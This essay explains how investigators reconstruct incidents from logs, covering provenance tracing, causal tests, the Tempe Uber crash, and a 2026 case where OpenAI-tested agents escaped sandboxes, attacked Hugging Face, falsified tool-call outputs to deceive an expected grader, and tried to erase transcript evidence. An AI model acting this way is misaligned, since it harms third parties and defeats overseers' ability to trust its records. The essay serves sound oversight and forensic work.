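An investigator who has complete, unaltered and correctly timed log entries still has to find the cause among them. One computer can log more than a million events in a day, and nearly all of them may be irrelevant to the damage. Investigators therefore often start from the damage and work backward.

### Tracing backward from the damage

*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) presented BackTracker, a tool for tracing computer break-ins to their cause. It builds a provenance graph from a log of system calls. The administrator picks something clearly wrong, such as a changed file, and the tool reads the log backward from the end. It keeps an event only if the event could have affected something already in the graph early enough to contribute to the problem.

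Suppose a technician at a plant finds a wrong value in a settings file at time 8. The tool would read the log in this order:

| Time | Event | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Program P reads a calendar file | No, P is not yet in the graph |
| 6 | P writes the settings file | Yes, P joins the graph |
| 5 | A command shell starts P | Yes |
| 4 | A backup program reads the settings file | No, reading does not change the file |
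| 3 | The shell reads a list of users | Yes |
| 2 | The web server starts the shell | Yes |
| 1 | The web server receives data from an outside address | Yes |

P read the calendar only after it had written the settings, so the calendar cannot have influenced them. The remaining chain runs from the outside address through the web server, the shell and P to the damaged file. The list of users also stays in the graph, although it may have made no difference. King and Chen stress that something can affect an object without controlling it, so the graph contains possible influences rather than causes. An investigator can also trace forward from the outside address to find what else the intruder may have affected.

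In March 2003, King and Chen noticed that somebody had modified the login program on a computer they had set up to attract attackers. The log covered 24 hours and contained 1,204,166 events. Backward tracing reduced them to 9,825, and filtering reduced those to 28.

Some of the filters risk hiding an attack. For example, the shell reads a history file when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so every session depends on all the earlier ones. Ignoring that file removes a lot of clutter, but it would also hide an attack that used the file. Hiding files that no program changed during the logged period is safer, because no chain of events in the log can run through them.

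A missing entry can stop the trace. If the log had lost the event at time 2, nothing would connect the shell to the web server. *SherAgent* (2026), which proposes a tracing tool, criticizes earlier methods for stalling this way. The trace also stops at a network connection unless the owner of the other computer shares its log, as happened when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, matched their records of an attack in July 2026.

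### Why long-running programs link almost everything

A log of system calls shows what goes into a program and what comes out, but not what happens inside. Suppose a web server runs for a month, handles 100,000 requests and then writes one harmful file. Any of the requests could have influenced the file, so a graph built from the log links all of them to it, even if only one was responsible. If the server also reads from a database that has run just as long, tracing the file back through the graph also brings in everything that went into the database.

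Researchers call this dependency explosion. *ProGQL* (2025), which describes a system for searching provenance graphs, attributes it to tools that rely mainly on Lamport's happened-before relation. That relation shows only that one event could have affected another. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the resulting graphs can have more than a million links, and that a survey of technical managers suggested analysts should ideally get about 10 to 100.

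Newer tools estimate which links matter. NoDoze gives priority to events that have rarely occurred before, and DepImpact scores events and passes the scores backward from the alert. *Minos* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models instead. One model generates a likely earlier step in the attack, and another searches the log for it. If a search would return more than 50 events, the system first narrows it. Two models then generate opposing arguments about whether an event was malicious or harmless, and a third classifies it.

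Wang and colleagues compared the tools on 14 attacks from public datasets. The attacks consisted of 24 events on average.

| Method | Attack events found | Share of output that belonged to the attack | Average number of events in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 72% | 14% | 129 |
| DepImpact | 66% | 24% | 68 |
| One language model working alone | 40% | 15% | 120 |
| Minos | 92% | 64% | 35 |

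Minos found about 22 of the 24 attack events and added about 13 irrelevant ones, few enough for a person to check. It took about 21 minutes per attack, while NoDoze and DepImpact took seconds.

The test was easier than a real investigation, because each trace started from an event that the researchers knew to be the last step of the attack. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these public datasets. A more basic problem is that Minos keeps events that look like part of an attack, so it could discard an administrator's honest mistake as harmless even if that mistake let the attacker in. In one case, Minos missed a quarter of the attack because it misidentified a later event as the beginning.

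### Listing every possible history

A provenance graph can contain only events that left entries. In *Finite State Machine Approach to Digital Event Reconstruction* (2004), Pavel Gladyshev and Ahmed Patel proposed a method that can also reveal unrecorded events. The investigator models the system as a set of possible states, with rules for how each event changes one state into another. They then work backward from the state in which they found the system, through every sequence of events that could have produced it, and discard the sequences that contradict other evidence. If the model is correct, the evidence establishes any claim that is true in every remaining sequence.

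Gladyshev and Patel describe a printer that only Alice and Bob can use. Alice says she has never used it. The printer puts each new job in the first free slot of its memory and accepts only one job per person at a time. After printing a job, it frees the slot but leaves the owner's name there until another job overwrites it. The investigator finds Bob's name in the first two slots but does not find Alice's name in any slot.

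This proves that Alice used the printer, even though it seems to favor her. Bob could have only one job waiting at a time, and if he had been the only user, it would always have gone into the first slot. Alice's job must therefore have been in the first slot at some point when Bob's went into the second, and a later job of Bob's overwrote her name.

The method works for physical equipment too. Suppose a controller orders an open door to shut at 09:00, and at 09:10 the door's sensor reads "open". Perhaps the motor failed, somebody opened the door by hand after it had shut, or the sensor is stuck on "open". Two of these may also have happened together, so five histories fit:

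- A: The motor failed and the sensor works.
- B: The door shut, somebody opened it, and the sensor works.
- C: The door shut and stayed shut, but the sensor is stuck.
- D: The motor failed and the sensor is stuck.
- E: The door shut, somebody opened it, and the sensor is stuck.

Further evidence removes some of them:

| Further evidence | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Motor's power log shows a normal closing run at 09:00 | A, D | B, C, E |
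| Camera image shows the door open at 09:10 | C | A, B, D, E |
| Guard saw the door shut at 09:04 | A, D | B, C, E |
| Sensor follows the door correctly in a test at 09:30 | C, D, E | A, B |
| Control room's log also contains the reading "open" | None | All five |
| Badge log shows somebody in the corridor at 09:06 | None | All five |

The control room's log doesn't help because its reading came from the same sensor. The badge entry makes B and E more likely, but the person who badged in could have walked past the door without touching it.

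The power log and the camera image together rule out all the possibilities except B and E. Somebody opened the door in both, so the investigator doesn't need to know whether the sensor works to conclude that somebody opened it. If the guard is also right, this happened between 09:04 and 09:10.

The conclusion can be wrong if the model leaves out a possibility. Suppose nobody opened the door, and the motor ran normally but its coupling to the door had broken, so the door never moved. The five histories don't include this case, but it fits both the power log and the camera image. The guard's observation would rule it out, but without the guard the investigator would wrongly blame a person. Similarly, the sensor test at 09:30 rules out C, D and E only if the fault does not come and go.

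Large systems also have too many states to list by hand. A system of twenty components, each with two states, has over a million possible combinations and many more possible histories. Investigators therefore usually model only the part of the system in dispute.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Investigators who know the history must still work out which events in it were causes. The usual counterfactual test is to ask whether the outcome would have occurred if one factor had been different. With software, an investigator can sometimes carry out this test by replay, which means running a system again from its recorded inputs. King and Chen ran their computer inside a virtual machine that could replay an attack instruction by instruction, and they used the replays to apply improved versions of their logger to past attacks. An investigator who changes one input before the replay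 can see what else changes, although a human attacker might then have behaved differently too.

The simple test fails when two causes coincide and each is sufficient. Suppose a pressure monitor and a temperature monitor both send a pump a shutdown command at the same moment. If either command had been missing, the other would still have stopped the pump, so the test implies that neither command caused the shutdown.

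Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed this problem in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They describe a system by equations. Let *P* = 1 if the pressure monitor sends its command, *T* = 1 if the temperature monitor does, and *S* = 1 if the pump stops. Then

*S* = 1 if *P* = 1 or *T* = 1, and otherwise *S* = 0.

Their definition lets the investigator change other facts before applying the test. If the temperature monitor had sent nothing (*T* = 0), the pump would have stopped with the pressure command and kept running without it. The pressure command is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the temperature command. To prevent misuse of this freedom, the definition also requires that the pump still stop when the pressure command is present, even if the investigator restores any of the intermediate steps to what actually happened.

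In 2015, Halpern simplified the definition so that an investigator may hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under that version, the two commands together are the cause of the shutdown, and each command is part of that cause.

The restriction on intermediate steps matters if the pressure command arrived first and the pump had already stopped when the temperature command arrived. The equations then need another variable for whether the pump acted on the temperature command. It did not, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed, the pump would have kept running without the pressure command, so only the pressure command is a cause. Clock error may make it impossible to tell this case from the previous one, unless the pump's controller logged which command it acted on.

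The equations come from knowledge of how the pump works, which a list of timed commands does not contain. Two investigators who choose different variables can also reach different answers from the same log.

### Why-Because Analysis

Accident investigators have a more practical procedure called Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University in Germany developed in the 1990s. The investigator starts with the accident, asks why it happened, and draws an arrow to it from each factor that passes the counterfactual test. The investigator then does the same for each of those factors.

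A second test checks whether the factors with arrows to an event would together have guaranteed it. If not, the graph is missing a cause. Suppose the door in the example belongs to a cold store that had warmed up by 09:30. The open door passes the counterfactual test, but it would not have warmed the store if the air outside had been colder, so the warm outside air must be added to the graph.

This method is also hard to apply when two commands would each have been enough to stop a pump, because neither passes the first test. Investigators can instead treat "at least one command arrived" as a single factor, then explain each command separately.

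The factors may be events, lasting conditions or things somebody failed to do. Many leave no log entries, so the investigator has to find them by other means.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not assign blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

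The car's log shows how the software interpreted the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
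| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the pedestrian's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could therefore track her until the crash without detecting that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

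The sequence of labels is good evidence of what went wrong, even though the labels were false, like "side impact" in the Cruise crash. It rules out the possibility that the sensors missed the pedestrian. Only Uber supplied the record of the labels, although the car's Volvo modules confirmed Uber's data on the car's motion.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it was worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. After that second, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Because of a communication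 delay, it is unclear from the log whether the slowdown began before the operator took control.

The suppression alone does not clearly pass the counterfactual test. According to the NTSB, when the suppression began, preventing the collision already required harder braking than the design permitted. Without the suppression but with the same braking limits, the car would probably still have hit her, though earlier braking could have reduced its speed at impact.

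The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the company's tablet and that her personal phone was in her bag. Several records contradicted her:

- A camera inside the car showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the center console before the trip. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact.
- The tablet's log contained no interaction around the time of the crash.
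- Records from a video service showed her account streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58.

The streaming record alone shows only that the account was playing a show, because a phone can stream in a bag. The phone in the console was out of the camera's view. But the tablet's log rules out her explanation for looking down, and together the three records make any explanation other than the phone unlikely. Small clock errors would not matter, since the show was streaming throughout the trip.

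The video from the front of the car could also have misled investigators, in the operator's favour, because the pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much farther than the video suggests. In a police test with the same car, an officer saw a colleague, dressed like the pedestrian and with a bicycle, from 637 feet away. That distance is a maximum, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for the colleague. Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

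Other tests examined whether Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have prevented the crash. Uber had disabled it while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on, changing the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors in its simulation. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scenario on a track with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

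Uber's simulation is weaker evidence. It used software from six months after the crash, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had changed the software in light of the crash, so its success in the same scenario is little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

The Tempe crash required every safeguard to fail, whereas either of the two shutdown commands was enough to stop the pump. An attentive operator, active Volvo brakes or better software would each probably have prevented the crash. Each failure therefore passes the counterfactual test, so the test gives no reason to call any one of them the main cause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. That ranking involves a judgment about responsibility, or about what a person in each role should have done.

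The vehicle's log does not record the underlying causes of the crash. NTSB investigators learned about those from interviews, company documents and state rules. Uber had no safety division, and in autumn 2017 it reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Its cameras could reveal phone use, but it rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Arizona did not require companies to submit an application for this kind of testing.

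Conditions such as a poor safety culture or the lack of a second operator are also harder to test. Volvo could simulate working brakes, but nobody can rerun the trip with a better safety culture. A second operator might have noticed the first operator's phone or spotted the woman, or might have been looking at a laptop. The NTSB's conclusion that these conditions contributed is plausible, but it rests on research about how people monitor machines and on judgment about the company.

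### When a crash counts as involving driver assistance

In Tempe, the operator disengaged the automated system when she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. If regulators counted only crashes in which the system was on at impact, they would leave this one out, even though the system had driven the car for the previous 19 minutes.

US rules avoid this by using a time window. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, treats a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts, even if the system did not turn on. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible.

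NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had shown how much the time window before impact matters. In June 2022 the agency reported that in 16 crashes involving emergency and road maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before the first impact. A company that counted only crashes in which the system was still on at impact could have excluded many of these. Autopilot also disengages when the driver brakes at the last moment or when it can no longer handle the situation, so the timing alone does not show that Tesla designed it to switch off to keep crashes out of the count.

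A 30-second window can also misclassify crashes. At 60 mph, a car covers half a mile in that time. A driver might turn off driver assistance, leave the highway and hit another car at an intersection 25 seconds later. That crash would fall within the window, although the assistance may have had nothing to do with it. If the driver had turned it off 31 seconds before the crash, the crash would fall outside the window, even if half an hour of assisted driving had left the driver inattentive.

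Whether the order requires a company to report a crash also depends on the consequences. With Level 2 assistance, a company has to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. If a vehicle only needs towing, the company has to report the crash for an automated driving system but not for Level 2 assistance. Comparing the raw totals for the two kinds of system would therefore be misleading.

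A company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice of the crash from any source, including a customer complaint or a news report. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will therefore probably learn of more crashes than one that relies on complaints. Reports may also misidentify the type of system involved. NHTSA acknowledges that companies confused automated driving with Level 2 assistance in some earlier reports, and says it is working with them on corrections.

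The totals are therefore useful mainly for deciding which crashes to investigate. To find out whether the assistance caused a particular crash, an investigator needs the car's log from well before the window began, and has to ask what would have happened if the driver had driven unaided.

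## How investigators reconstruct what AI agents did

Investigators tracing an AI agent's actions often have to follow them from the computers where the agent ran to computers owned by someone else. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face had its server logs. Both companies published reconstructions, as did a team of outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to read the transcripts.

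The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a target program to obtain a secret string. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

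OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a shared internal package store. Some misused it to reach the internet and to leave messages for other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

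### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had reached its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. OpenAI traced the activity to ExploitGym but still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

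The connection emerged on July 20. OpenAI's responders had saved files from an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping stolen data. The files included credentials (keys or passwords) for Hugging Face. When OpenAI reported them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

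An unrelated attacker who collected leaked passwords could have produced both of these matches. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, and the login for the storage account had also leaked publicly. Together, the two matches were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. But such an attacker would have had little reason to leave the name of an internal OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records. OpenAI is also cautious about the credentials, saying that on their own they made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

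Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He reports that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. Neither company could easily have made this connection alone. Hugging Face's records contained a server name and an account, but not the software behind them. OpenAI had found the credentials but did not know that Hugging Face had linked them to an attack.

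### What Hugging Face's logs could show

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the company recovered about 17,600 actions the attackers took between July 9 and 13, or roughly 160 an hour over about 108 hours. Hugging Face recovered them from its own logs and from agent logs on an outside computer that the attackers had used as a base, so even the victim's account relies in part on records from the attackers' side.

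Hugging Face wrote about "the agent", but a month later the transcripts showed that hundreds of agents had taken part. Many of them sent their requests through the same relay computers and shared the same stolen credentials, so a request from one agent could look just like a request from another. This makes it much harder for the target of such an attack to count the attackers than to count their actions.

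A third record came from a threat-intelligence service independent of both companies, which catalogued two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored files. It listed 544 objects and retrieved 510, with upload times from 17:01:52 UTC on July 11 to 01:38:36 on July 12. Those eight and a half hours cover only about 8% of the campaign, but they help check the other accounts. OpenAI dates the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 on July 11, shortly before the uploads began. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped running at around 01:30 on July 12, within about ten minutes of the last upload, which may be why the uploads ended.

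It is harder to establish what the agents did not touch. *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* (Shivam) reports Hugging Face's statement that the agents accessed no customer content except ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. That statement depends on Hugging Face's logs being complete. OpenAI's transcripts offer a partial check because they record downloads the agents made. OpenAI describes agents downloading private files belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The two companies may be describing overlapping material, since the benchmarks share many tasks, but their wordings do not quite match.

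### Getting enough transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The data they could use grew a great deal during that time:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | A first draft without confident conclusions |
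| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Discovery that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A fuller chronology and the discovery of falsified tool calls |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much this search had missed, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

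For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the location of the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The new rule was better because it depended much less on what OpenAI already knew about the attack, and a search for known signs of an intrusion can miss actions nobody thought to look for.

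More data also helped the researchers correct misreadings. The word PHASEONE appeared throughout the messages, and the researchers at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name used by two agents with the same task. One had started the board, and the other had handed out hundreds of assignments.

The board's data also needed interpretation. OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from the relevant part of Artifactory, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that the agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments, because the agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the 1.2 million entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus some that the researchers could not classify. Counting each raw entry as a message would have overstated the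 amount of communication about seventeenfold.

### Putting a time on each action

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time stamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover those with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or by receiving a reply from a website that contained it. They used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. If two fixed points *a* and *b* are *n* steps apart, then

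time of step *k* = time of *a* + (*k* / *n*) × (time of *b* − time of *a*).

Suppose an agent learned that it was 10:00, took 40 steps, and then learned that it was 10:20. The method places the tenth step at 10:05. But if the fifth step was a program that ran for 15 minutes and the others were equally short, the tenth step happened at about 10:16.

To test the method, the researchers removed one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds. 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

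This test overstates the method's accuracy for a typical action because known times tend to occur close together, and when the researchers removed one, another was often nearby. So they also asked OpenAI to retrieve exact times for 20 actions. The ten fixed points in this sample were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimated times to within a few minutes. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript, or in a long stretch without a known time, may be hours off.

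Errors of a few minutes matter little for the course of the attack. An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of July 10, others gained deeper access during July 11, and hundreds joined in over several hours. Such errors matter more when two agents seem to have made the same discovery independently. In one case, the reconstruction placed an apparently falsified tool call before the message board existed. The researchers think either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was badly wrong, or the tool call was not falsified.

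Investigators can also use messages to order events through Lamport's happened-before relation, which needs no time stamps. The researchers relied heavily on such links, matching the moment when one agent wrote a message with the moment when another read it.

### Measuring what was missing

The researchers repeated their test with the larger set of transcripts, using 100 random messages from July 7 to 13. An AI model searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For another six, it found only the agent that had probably written the message or the program that sent it, and for the remaining one it found nothing.

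Most of the six cases had an explanation. Some transcripts ended before the agent stopped working. In other cases, the agent's computing environment had reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the transcript. One agent lost its record of two sampled messages this way, and later wrote in its chain of thought that it could see messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

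Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Even if the model traced every message correctly, finding 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

The estimate is useful because Artifactory stored the messages separately from the transcripts, so a reset that erased part of a transcript left the agent's messages on the board. But the two records were not completely independent, because agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory by the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20 and could probably delete messages. In the period they studied, the researchers saw agents try to delete or change messages but saw none succeed. The researchers had no transcripts from July 19, when agents moved further into OpenAI's own systems.

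The test also covers only activity that left a message on the main board. Agents sometimes exchanged messages elsewhere, including in Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that agents sent through Artifactory. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the messages and the selected transcripts. Investigators could find such an agent by checking Hugging Face's logs for actions that match no transcript. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers report matching the 17,600 recovered actions with the transcripts one by one.

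### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified. Some show output that the command did not produce, and others show a command that never ran. In one test, an agent appeared to tell its computer to print "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST".

The agents had a practical reason to do this. They had worked out how to calculate the secret strings without using the specified flaws, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the strings. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier estimate, which used a looser definition of interest, was about 50%.

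All the falsified calls the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognize. The count of 96 is a minimum, because the AI model that searched for them missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. An agent that falsified its transcript skilfully would also be harder to find than one that printed "SPOOFTEST".

Wijk and colleagues give a reason to doubt that there was much hidden falsification. Going from a crude test to tampering that leaves no trace is a large step, so they would expect some agents to have been caught partway. An agent also had to take visible steps before it could falsify anything, so its transcript should contain a point after which its tool calls become suspect. Both arguments make widespread hidden tampering unlikely, but they are weaker against a few isolated cases, which the researchers say they cannot rule out.

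An investigator can trust a typical tool call much more than the 7% share of transcripts suggests, because most transcripts are extremely long and the known tests affected only a few calls in each. But an agent that wanted to hide something would falsify the calls that matter most to an investigator. For actions outside the sandbox, the best check is the other party's log. If a transcript shows a harmless command at the moment Hugging Face recorded a download, the transcript is probably wrong. A tamper-evident log would not have solved the problem, because these entries were already false when OpenAI's software recorded them.

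The two reports seem to disagree about how far the tampering got. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say falsified outputs appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but neither report says they do. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before both were published, so they could not address the difference.

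Agents also tried to remove past actions from their transcripts. Some edited log files inside their sandboxes, which had no effect because OpenAI stored the real transcripts elsewhere. Some tried to force a reset, which would have erased recent entries. The researchers found no sign that any agent had succeeded by July 13, although a successful reset would have erased much of the evidence that it had happened.

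### AI models as readers of the transcripts

Many of the transcripts run to several million tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. If the average were three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one transcript and almost a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. The researchers had six days and gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

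The researchers ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. The model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another instance of the model then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers read some of the passages themselves, but did not have time to study the results of every search because the models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

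The models made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls.

Wijk and colleagues found that some of the errors were systematic, with the model often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second instance to review the case, it said that the first instance might have made the behaviour sound too worrying,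 because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, was also one of the two models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model accounted for the rest. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but say they might have missed them. A second instance of the same model would be a poor check on the first, since both may miss the same errors. A different company's model would be a more independent check. Hugging Face used one, the open model GLM 5.2, in its own investigation, but that investigation used different records, so its results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted the transcripts correctly.

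The mistakes matter more for some findings than for others. A simple text search can identify transcripts that mention the message board, and a reader can check a quoted message directly. Anyone with the data could repeat the calculation behind the researchers' count of 429 messages with valid cryptographic signatures. Claims about what the agents never did depend much more on the model's thoroughness. If the model would notice a subtle falsification half of the time, its search is only twice as likely to find nothing when there is no falsification as when there is one. Two of the three models in Dai and colleagues' test achieved close to that detection rate.

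Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they used AI models because people could not have examined this much material in the time available. Despite the errors, their results are considerably more informative than a few dozen transcripts read by hand, which could not have shown how many agents took part or how the projects fitted together. People could improve the method by reading a random sample of passages in full, without seeing the model's verdicts, to estimate how often the model misses each kind of behaviour.

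### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions. The period excluded the first message boards, which agents had created during training in May, and most of the damage to OpenAI's systems, which came later. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. On these subjects, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account. For example, OpenAI reports that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model, but outsiders have not checked this.

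The researchers could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves. They also could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. For June 26 to July 6, they saw only one transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one, so the researchers paraphrased others. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Some of the gaps still prevent readers from checking the reasoning. For example, the researchers first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding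 the board. They then argue that the share of lost activity was lower, about 3–4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons.

OpenAI's conduct counts against the suspicion that it was hiding the worst transcripts. It repeated the test that showed its first selection to be inadequate, published the unflattering result through the researchers' report, and supplied about a thousand more transcripts. It had at first declined to assemble such a set, saying this would take substantial additional time. The researchers had told OpenAI they were willing to publish with the smaller set if they could describe its limits.

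### Voluntary and compulsory access

All this depended on OpenAI's consent. A company that expected to look bad could refuse access or limit it to the less damaging records. The published investigations would then make the industry look better than it is, even if each one was honest. This is the main argument for compulsory access. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, can subpoena records and does not need the company's consent.

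Wijk and colleagues provide some support for this argument. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite outsiders again.

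The main argument for voluntary access is that it can start early. The three researchers arrived nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, while the company was still investigating. They could question nine OpenAI researchers working on the investigation and ask for data that nobody had yet thought to collect. They published on August 26, less than seven weeks after the attack began, whereas the NTSB's report on Tempe came out the year after the crash. Some records might also have disappeared before a slower investigation could reach them.

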